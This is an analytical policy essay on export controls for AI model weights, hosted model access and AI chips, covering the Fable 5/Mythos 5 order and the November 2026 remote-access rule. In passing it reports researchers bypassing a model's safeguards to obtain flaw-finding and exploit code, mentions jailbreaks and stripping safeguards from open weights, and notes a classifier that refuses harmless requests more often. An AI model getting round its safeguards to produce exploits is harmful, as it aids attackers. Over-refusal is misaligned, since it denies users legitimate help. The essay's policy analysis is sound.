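Training compute has advantages as a criterion for listing model weights. A developer knows the figure before training ends and cannot change it by making the model do badly on a test. Within a generation, models trained with more compute are usually more capable. The link is weak across generations because newer models often match older ones with a fraction of the compute.

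Such savings would have made the American floor too low. Suppose an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is as good as an older closed model that took eight times as much. The floor would rise only to 2 × 10^26, so closed models trained with between 2 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP would still need a licence, including some that were no better than the open model. The floor could also end up too high. If a company published a mediocre model trained with 10^27 FLOP, no closed model trained with less would need a licence, however dangerous it was.

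The number of parameters is easier to check, because anyone with the file can count them, but it is a poor guide to training compute. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time. It has two-thirds more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute to train. Models of this type will nearly always reach China's fixed parameter limit before its fixed compute limit. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time would need about 330 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times what DeepSeek-V3 used. The parameter limit covers three of the four models in Rong's list.

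Rank is closest to the meaning of "quality", since it comes from tests of what models can do, but it depends on which tests are used. Open models, most of them Chinese, do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, so a ranking based on public benchmarks would restrict more Chinese models. A company could also keep its model out of the top ten by not submitting it or by submitting a weaker version.

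The larger difficulty with rank is that it compares a model with the wrong group. Suppose a closed Chinese model is in eighth place and below both other limits. If American companies released three better closed models, it would drop to eleventh and no longer need a licence, although no foreign buyer could download anything like it. If the seven models above it were all open, it would stay restricted, although buyers could already get seven better ones. The American floor rises when somebody publishes a model, whereas the Chinese one depends on the leading models, whether or not they are published.

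Four hypothetical closed models show where each rule gives the wrong result. The example assumes that the most advanced published model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and ranks third in the world. Of the four closed models, only the third has more than 2 trillion parameters.

| Closed model | Entry 4E091 | China's draft | Can a buyer download something as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 25th | Licence | Licence | Yes |
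| Efficient leader, 8 × 10^25 FLOP, 1st | No licence | Licence | No |
| Large and ordinary, 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 20th | No licence | Licence | Yes |
| Hacking specialist, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 40th overall | No licence | No licence under the three tests | No |

A rule that tracked comparable quality would require a licence for the second and fourth models but not the other two. Entry 4E091 gives the correct result only for the third, and the three Chinese tests only for the second. These cases were chosen to be difficult, and both rules would often give the correct result for an ordinary new model from a leading company. Still, a government would most want to control leading models that were trained efficiently, and the American entry would not have covered them. It was right to base the entry on what buyers can already download, but the entry used a poor measure of this.

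Any general measure has trouble with a model that specializes in hacking. The Chinese draft separately prohibits exports of technology for generating malicious code and restricts exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. Such entries are closer to what a government fears, but they also overlap with public models sooner. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 was available to download while the proposal was pending. That model had already built working attacks on Firefox, but the exemption for public technology would cover it. To list a private hacking model sensibly, officials would have to test it against GLM-5.3 on the same flaws and repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open model appeared.

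## Controlling hosted access and chips instead of copies

Both attempts to list model weights dealt with a file that crosses a border, but most users of a closed model never receive the file. They send a request, the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and only the answer comes back. A government can therefore control such a model by imposing requirements on the one company that holds the copies. It can also control the chips that every large model needs, which are physical goods that have to be shipped.

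### Why a hosted model is easier to control

A hosted model is about as controllable as a product can be by the standards of the 1990s computer studies. The provider knows where every copy is. Customers depend on the provider for each answer, so they lose the model when the provider closes their accounts, and they have no copy to resell. The provider can also ask customers who they are, record what they do and refuse particular requests.

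A company that hosts its AI model can change the product after selling access to it. Anthropic runs small AI systems called classifiers alongside its Claude models to detect and block requests that look like hacking. If someone gets around a classifier, Anthropic can train a better one and apply it to every customer at once. Moonshot cannot do that for copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded.

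Hosting has weak points too. Customers can resell access to their accounts, and a rival can distil the model through an ordinary account. Some users "jailbreak" a model by wording requests so that its safeguards fail. A provider also knows only what it has asked its customers, and an email address and a payment card do not show anyone's nationality, a gap that became important in June 2026.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

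On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw.

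The order also applied inside the United States, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as a "deemed export", so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

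Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the letter's two legal grounds. The first was Section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which covers emerging technologies and allows interim controls. The second was a rule that lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that an export control expert knew of no earlier use of the emerging technology power.

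BIS regularly sends private "is-informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking machines to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that this letter was new in its breadth, because it covered every foreigner in the world. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Section 1758 requires agencies to consider how far a technology has developed abroad, so skipping that review removed the usual occasion for asking about foreign models.

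### The argument about rival models

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Kimi is Chinese, so Chinese users could have got that code without Fable 5.

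More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

The argument is convincing about what the Amazon researchers obtained, even though it rests on Anthropic's own tests, but it is much weaker about the model as a whole. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If officials feared that one bypass would lead to others, they had to compare Kimi K2.7 with Mythos 5, and Kimi would presumably have been less capable. Anthropic answered that the bypass had exposed none of these rarer abilities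 and that no tester had found a method that unlocked them broadly. The disagreement was therefore about how well the safeguards would hold, and neither the Wassenaar criteria nor Part 768 includes a test for that.

### The withdrawal

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a group of trusted American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he referred to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

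The main change in the meantime was to the safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also refused harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and more staff for joint testing. This suggests that officials withdrew the order because the safeguards had improved, not because they accepted the argument about rival models.

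Some speculated that the government had another motive. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, after which the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. But AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month, so a campaign against one company is a less likely explanation.

The order took effect within hours, faster than any control on files or chips could. It was also very crude, because it was meant to keep a model from a few foreign intelligence services but also cut off American companies that were using the model to find their own flaws. A provider that had already checked its customers' nationality could have complied by cutting off fewer of them, but it would have had to ask millions of people for identity documents.

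### Whether using a model is an export

BIS may not have had the power to issue the order. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the agency's website, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. A bill already before Congress would hardly be necessary if BIS had the power to control remote access. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet.

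Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending technology transfer law to the "mere usage" of a model. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, asked a federal court to strike the order down. Lutnick withdrew it a week after the company sued, so that case may never settle whether the law covers usage. China's draft catalogue avoids the question by exempting online access.

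Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Officials who use a private letter also avoid the selection criteria, because they do not have to write a clear specification or show that foreign buyers have no other source. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the same hearing that the government was increasingly making policy this way instead of through open rules for everyone.

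### How controllable AI chips are

An order to a provider works only if the provider obeys American law. Chips are a useful point of control for a government because a developer in Beijing needs them as much as one in San Francisco. The table applies the features from the 1990s Stanford list to the chips in AI data centres, and adds rental.

| Feature | AI chips | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
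| Number of makers | Nvidia designs most of them | Easier |
| Price | Tens of thousands of dollars each, but tens of millions for a large group | Easier for large buyers only |
| Transport | They have to cross borders physically, but a few fit in a suitcase | Easier for large shipments only |
| Installation | Thousands together need a building with heavy power and cooling | Easier |
| Dependence on the maker | Owners want software and repairs, but can run the chips for years without the maker's staff | Mixed |
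| Number sold | Millions | Harder |
| Sales channel | Server makers, dealers and cloud companies resell them | Harder |
| Rental | A customer can use chips in another country over the internet | Harder |

In 1995, computer companies thought they could easily track between 200 and several thousand machines. There are at least hundreds of times as many AI chips, so nobody can expect to track each one. However, training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, so smuggling 50 would not be enough to supply a leading developer. Moving 50,000 would involve freight companies and customs officers, and running them would take a very large amount of electricity.

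A government can also attach conditions to sales of physical goods, including quantity limits, which it could not impose on a file that users copy for free. In a January 2026 rule on licences for certain AI chips for China, BIS limited total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what the maker ships to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

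Exporters have found ways around technical limits before. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that the first chip controls, from 2022, relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Makers could sell chips with "configurable" speeds that buyers could adjust after the sale, and developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The 1990s thresholds had failed in much the same ways, because owners could add processors later or cluster ordinary machines.

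The most prominent case of suspected diversion concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), Megaspeed is suspected of sending advanced Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. It is not known how many of those chips, if any, ended up in China.

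Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Officials took a long time to establish where the chips were, even though there was one dominant maker and the buyer was so large. BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The requested budget is about 2.5% of the reported value of Megaspeed's deals.

### Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones

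Chinese companies make AI chips, so they easily meet the first element of the US foreign availability test, which is that the item be available in fact. The quality and quantity elements are harder to meet. CSIS describes the surprise in September 2023 when Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, although US controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from going below 14 or 16 nanometres. The processor proved that SMIC could make a 7-nanometre chip. But a phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip, and one successful product does not show how many good chips a factory delivers each month.

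Computing capacity gives a rough upper limit on quantity. By the Epoch Brief's figures, China has added only about a seventh as much AI capacity as the United States since 2022, and not all of that came from Chinese chips. This total covers several years, and Chinese production may have grown a great deal recently.

The behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests that good chips are scarce in China. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, though barred from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, could rent them through third parties. Renting abroad is inconvenient and exposes a company to American rules, so a developer with enough good chips at home would have less reason to do it. It might still rent abroad if its engineers know Nvidia's software or the foreign data centre is cheaper.

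On this evidence, AI chips probably do not count as available abroad if the control is meant to slow China's leading developers. They could under Part 768, which counts only the needs of the armed forces. Chinese factories might be able to meet those needs even if they fall far short of what civilian developers want. The US control would then count as ineffective, although most of the capability that worries American officials comes from civilian developers.

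### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November, BIS's chip controls depended on which company received the hardware. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes 31 May guidance confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the subsidiary is located. But the same subsidiary could rent time on chips that a Malaysian company had bought. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives closing this gap as the new rule's purpose.

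According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence since 19 November if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

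BIS therefore controls the chip and does not have to claim that renting is an export. The rule still applies to chips already installed in data centres, because US regulations treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. An operator in Malaysia that bought chips for local banks would need a licence before renting them to a large Chinese developer.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

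989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in both the American and the Chinese entries for model weights. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in about four months. A limit of 760 H100s therefore stops a Chinese company from training a leading model at one data centre without a licence, while still allowing useful work.

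A developer might try to rent 700 chips in each of 20 places. The rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. Training one model across 20 sites would need such links, so the sites would count as one. Answering customers' questions or generating practice data would not need them, because each site can work alone. The rule therefore restricts training more than everyday use.

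BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. In the 1990s Commerce had rejected licensing sales to friendly countries because that would reduce trade too much. In 2026 it accepted some loss of trade to know who has the chips. The same rule formally removed entry 4E091, the US control on model weights.

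### Early effects and criticism

The rule had been in force for just over two weeks by early December, so most claims about its effects are still predictions. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access entirely.

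That would be a considerable delay. If a developer publishes every six months, its best model is on average three months old, compared with six months if it publishes once a year. The availability lag would therefore grow by about three months even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. Other open-weight developers could fill the gap, unless they depend on the same rented chips. Moonshot has a commercial reason to emphasise the harm, but it seems unlikely to have invented its dependence on American chips.

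Morrison Foerster criticises the rule for making contestable claims about the legal status of remote-access deals that companies made before it took effect. Operators with existing Chinese customers must get a licence or "face future export restrictions", but they don't know exactly what that means. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, and is accepting them until 19 January 2027. The firm suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds linked data centres together.

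Members of Congress have mostly complained that the government does too little. One Senate proposal would have Commerce track AI chips after they are sold, which would address smuggling more directly than a rule about rental does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China. If Trump is right, diplomatic concerns contributed to the delay, and better tracking would not have removed them.

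The rule also depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. They have to check direct and indirect ownership, but a Chinese developer could rent through a company that hides its owners. The developer could also move its headquarters, as the company behind Manus did when it moved to Singapore. If the new parent company really is in Singapore, the rule no longer applies to it as a Chinese company.

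### Weights that are already public

Chip controls cannot recall a published model, and they do little to stop a small group from using one. Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips. If these were Nvidia H200s, which have about the same TPP as the H100, they would total roughly 316,000 TPP, under 3% of the new limit. A foreign data centre could run 37 copies of K3 for Chinese customers without a licence. The data centre rule would not cover a criminal group outside the embargoed countries, and smaller open models run on consumer hardware.

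Chips matter more for large-scale use of a published model. An intelligence service that wanted to run 10,000 copies of K3 at once, each looking for flaws in a different program, would need about 200,000 such chips. Chip controls will not prevent people from training a model to stop refusing requests, because that takes little computing. The much longer training that turned K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro took far more, so a shortage of chips could delay the next improvement even though everyone already has the model it would start from.

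## Should wide availability rule out a listing?

Chip controls do not remove published copies of Kimi K3, and adding its weights to a control list would not remove them either. Governments could still list the weights, because under the Wassenaar criteria they are only expected to consider foreign availability. A US president can also override a finding that an item is available abroad, as Clinton did in advance for commercial encryption. A stricter rule would keep an item off the list whenever buyers can easily get something comparable elsewhere.

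### What a futile control costs

The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) makes the most direct argument for the stricter rule. The subpanel, a group of outside experts, wrote that trying to control uncontrollable products hurts American firms abroad, makes export controls in general less credible and wastes government resources.

Most of the evidence comes from a 1987 National Academies study, in a chapter called "An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls". One company wanted to sell a $450,000 nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which analyses the structure of molecules, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument was not on the control list, but it needed a licence because it contained microprocessors and disk drives, which factories in several countries made by the million. Officials took 910 days to approve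 the sale. In the meantime, a German competitor sold several similar systems to Soviet bloc customers.

The same study examines a policy reversal that came close to an experiment. In April 1984 the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement for about half the categories of analytic instruments it controlled. By the third quarter of that year, US exports of analytic instruments were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. Eight months after lifting the requirement, the department reimposed it on many of the same instruments, and by the third quarter of 1985 exports were 12% lower than they would have been without the reversal. These estimates allow for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production. They cover one industry over a short period, but they are better evidence than the accompanying survey, in which 52% of 170 companies said they had lost sales mainly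 because of export controls.

Critics of the controls used a larger figure. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, which called the attempt to control the spread of such products "increasingly futile", cited the 1987 study's estimate that the system cost exporters $9.3 billion a year, about 15% of the trade under licence. The National Academies published the estimate but did not base their findings on it. The estimate compares the actual American system with one in which all CoCom members ran identical controls, so it measures what the United States lost by being stricter and slower than its allies. Some of that loss came from controlling goods the allies sold freely, but the estimate doesn't separate that part from the rest.

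The effort wasted on controlling widely available items is easier to see. A US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs". About two-thirds of individual licence applications were for items so ordinary that any CoCom member could ship them to China without asking the others. For sales to non-communist countries, officials took about as long to process these applications as those for sensitive items.

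Controls can also strengthen foreign competitors. In the 1987 survey, 38% of companies had customers who said they would prefer to switch to non-American suppliers. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) mentions many anecdotes of foreign manufacturers avoiding American parts to keep their products outside US re-export rules.

AI companies now make a similar argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that, after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, dozens of companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. It warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas" but gives no figures. Many signatories sell the chips or cloud services used to run open models.

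The cost argument is weaker for model weights than it was for spectrometers, because developers of closed models seldom export the weights. They would mainly lose foreign customers that want to run a model on their own servers and could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Chipmakers make their sales by shipping a physical product, so a futile control on chips would be expensive.

The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports*, a Cold War paper that supported strict controls, conceded that control "serves no purpose" where a foreign item is truly comparable and diplomats cannot eliminate the supply. But it argued that lost sales were relatively small and that controls saved money on defence.

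In a 1985 study, the Defense Department tried to measure that saving. It examined 79 applications, mostly rejected, for direct exports to the Soviet bloc, and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviet Union $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. But it did not check whether Soviet buyers could have got the same technology elsewhere. The estimate may support controls on technology that only the West had, but it does not help in deciding about items with other suppliers.

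### Four reasons to list an item anyway

A control may delay a buyer. Intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it acquired illegally, and Soviet documents suggested that it met only about a third of its requirements each year. The National Academies concluded in 1987 that controls raised costs for such a determined buyer and slowed it down but rarely stopped it completely.

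That is a real benefit, but it depends on the other supply being poor, small or illegal. A control does not delay a buyer who can legally download comparable weights. The prospect of delay is therefore a good reason for officials to check quantity and quality carefully before deciding that an item is available. If they find that it is, the control would not delay buyers.

A control may also stop unskilled users even if it can't stop governments. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, distinguish four groups of people who might misuse an open model:

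- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks;
- skilled developers, who can retrain a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it;
- well-resourced actors, with money, data and chips comparable to a developer's.

Encryption controls in the 1990s seem to have worked this way, since foreign ministries could protect their messages while most people's stayed readable. Published weights are different because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

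Hardware does hold ordinary users back, at least for the largest models. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which matters for legal tools such as takedown requests. A data centre operator doesn't need an export listing to refuse to run a modified copy of K3, although a government might need some other law to require the refusal.

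The third reason is that an entry may also cover the next version of an item. For example, the members deleted the old specification for etching machines in 2015, and the United States controlled newer machines in 2023. A licence requirement under a similar entry for AI could have applied to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 until the company published the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

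This argument is strong, but it does not conflict with the stricter rule, because an entry for the next version does not control the version already available. Officials then have to measure the difference between the two versions, which the compute threshold in the American entry did poorly.

Finally, a listing can support duties other than licensing. A government could list model weights, allow all exports under a general licence, and require exporters to report their safety tests or keep certain safeguards. American officials learned through export rules what encryption companies were building, and China's registration requirement gives its commerce ministry similar information.

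An export list is poorly suited to such duties because it covers only what crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. A dangerous model sold only to domestic customers would not be subject to them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which would avoid this gap. Export paperwork is also hardest on small companies. In the 1987 survey, they were two and a half times as likely as large exporters to have a licence refused. A listing might still be a useful stopgap in a country that has export powers but no law on testing.

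### Marginal risk

In the debate about open-weight models, researchers usually ask about marginal risk instead of foreign availability. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the additional risk that open models create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
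2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The second and fourth steps resemble a foreign availability assessment. Withholding an open model that explains facts about a virus achieves little if those facts are already in an encyclopedia, just as refusing to sell a machine achieves little if a competitor makes it. The third and fifth steps go further by considering defences. Part 768 does not, so a foreign machine counts as available however well prepared its potential victims are.

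Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because image models could run on a phone or laptop and anyone could adapt one to a particular person.

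In the second case, they thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general image models, but feasible to act against people who distribute versions made specially for such images. Some control over what others build from an item may therefore still be possible after the item is widely available.

NTIA's July 2024 report made the link with availability explicit. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if open weights made it greater than closed weights did, it was greater than the risk from other technology or lesser models, and it came from future models "over and above" those whose weights were already public. The last condition closely resembles the moving floor in the later American entry for weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time", but recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option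 of restricting some weights later.

NTIA also saw a problem with its own test. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may not find evidence that a model is too dangerous to publish until after it is published.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. By the autumn of 2026, GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox in a controlled test. This isn't evidence of criminal use, but it makes the 2024 assessment a poor guide to today's models. The assessment also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which now depends on open models lagging a few months behind.

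Developers have also started to use the availability test to justify releases. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it compared them with rivals. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that its release would not be substantially more dangerous than what already existed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that this baseline changes over time and that no outsider had overseen the decision.

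The objection has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose each new open model may be up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. If the first has a risk of R, then after n further releases the permitted risk is

R × 1.05^n

After 12 releases this is 1.8R, an increase of 80%, although every release passed the test. *Marginal risk is BS* similarly notes that ten companies each adding 1% a month raise the total by about 10%. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies may lower their standards suddenly after one of them does so, or gradually, in steps too small for anyone to notice.

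Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also recommend assessing a model as an attacker might modify it, since its original safeguards may not last. Reviewing the trend is better than comparing each model only with the one before, but it requires a fixed baseline. Export controls need a moving baseline, so officials deciding whether to license weights should compare them with what buyers can download today. When deciding whether a developer may publish a new model, officials should also ask how much the total risk has risen since some fixed date.

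Measurements of how much risk open models add compared with closed ones are still weak, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the amount unclear.

### Publishing to defeat a control

A rule that exempts available items gives companies a reason to make them available. Under the American entry for model weights, a developer could have removed its own model from control by publishing it, which would also have removed every closed model trained with less compute. A company that trails the leaders and earns little from hosted access has the least to lose by publishing. A government that wanted to defeat another country's control could pay for a single release.

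One publisher is enough. If ten developers have comparable models and each has a 10% chance of publishing in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The real figure could be higher or lower, because developers watch each other and do not decide independently. Most also have commercial reasons to publish, such as attracting users, and these probably matter more to them than an export rule.

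Governments could exclude publication by their own companies when assessing availability, as Part 768 does in effect. That would remove domestic developers' reward for publishing, but the copies they published would remain in circulation.

The 1991 subpanel on computers proposed expiry dates for controls, which do not reward publishing. Unless an agency successfully objected, controls would have lapsed after two years for a product costing $4,000 or less, after ten years for one costing $1 million or more, and after five years for most software. The idea suits model weights, but five years is far too long when open models trail closed ones by months. About a year would be more realistic.

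A check before the first release would address the incentive more directly. Part 768 already applies a similar principle to individual sales. The Secretary of Commerce must refuse a sale that would itself make the control ineffective. Under a similar rule for AI, officials would examine a model only if it was clearly more dangerous than anything public, and would exempt it from licensing once it was out. China's draft provides for a licence at this point, though an automatic one. In the United States, such a check would face the free speech objections that encryption controls met in the 1990s.

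*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a less drastic version, in which developers open their models in tiers as they demonstrate safety. This would preserve some control for longer, but a developer could still ignore the tiers and publish everything at once.

### Whose supply counts as foreign

Model weights from Moonshot count as outside supply under the Wassenaar criteria because China is not a member, while weights from Amazon do not because the United States is. The public-domain exclusion exempts both from control anyway, so the membership of the supplier's country matters mainly for unpublished items.

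If China joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, Chinese weights would no longer count as foreign in this sense, but existing copies would remain available. In the Stanford formula, L = max(C, F), Chinese models would move from F (outside supply) to C (the members' own leaks), and L would stay the same. L would stop rising only if the members also agreed to limit which models their companies train or publish.

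A treaty can instead restrict production itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, still under negotiation in 1991, was to ban the production and possession of chemical weapons and probably require governments to report trade in certain ingredients. The 1991 National Academies panel expected little long-term success from any control on the spread of weapons unless it officially included both the Soviet Union and China. Some of the countries that could supply such weapons were also targets of the existing controls. But the panel warned that as more countries join, it becomes harder to define exactly what is controlled. Including a rival also lets it block decisions, as Russia has done with its vetoes at Wassenaar.

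Amodei reached a similar conclusion about AI in July 2026. He wrote that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China's government would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. Z.ai's part in the framework with Concordia AI is modest evidence of interest among Chinese developers. The framework calls for suspending a release if a model crosses certain "red lines", but it is voluntary.

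Under the framework, if a model turns out to be too dangerous after publication, the response has to come from the wider group of people who host, adapt and use it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, also focuses on future models. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips of that power, so people could keep the model file but would have to run it in such a facility. Smaller open models could still run elsewhere. No government has adopted the draft, and its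 training limit is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

### What a listing could still achieve

Know-how is the hardest AI item to list well. In 1976 a US defence task force recommended controlling the knowledge needed to design and make advanced products, because it was the source of a country's industrial strength. The National Academies found in 1987 that officials had struggled to apply the idea, because people disagreed about which knowledge was "critical" and broad categories threatened to disrupt ordinary technical communication. The task force's advice to watch active transfers, such as training programmes and complete factories, was more practical. Officials can identify a transfer when an AI developer spends six months teaching a foreign team to train large models, but they would find it much harder to identify a useful remark at a conference.

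A test based on single units can make chips look less controllable than they are. The 1991 subpanel called computer hardware a commodity, which governments should not control, if it met at least six of eight conditions.

| Condition | Does a leading AI chip meet it? |
|---|---|
| At least 1 million made | Yes |
| Costs under $25,000 | Usually not |
| Made in at least two countries outside the control | Probably not at comparable quality |
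| Sold through several kinds of channel | Yes |
| Another product can do similar work | Yes, though often less well |
| Smaller than 1 cubic metre | Yes |
| Buyers need no special qualifications | Yes, apart from the export rules themselves |
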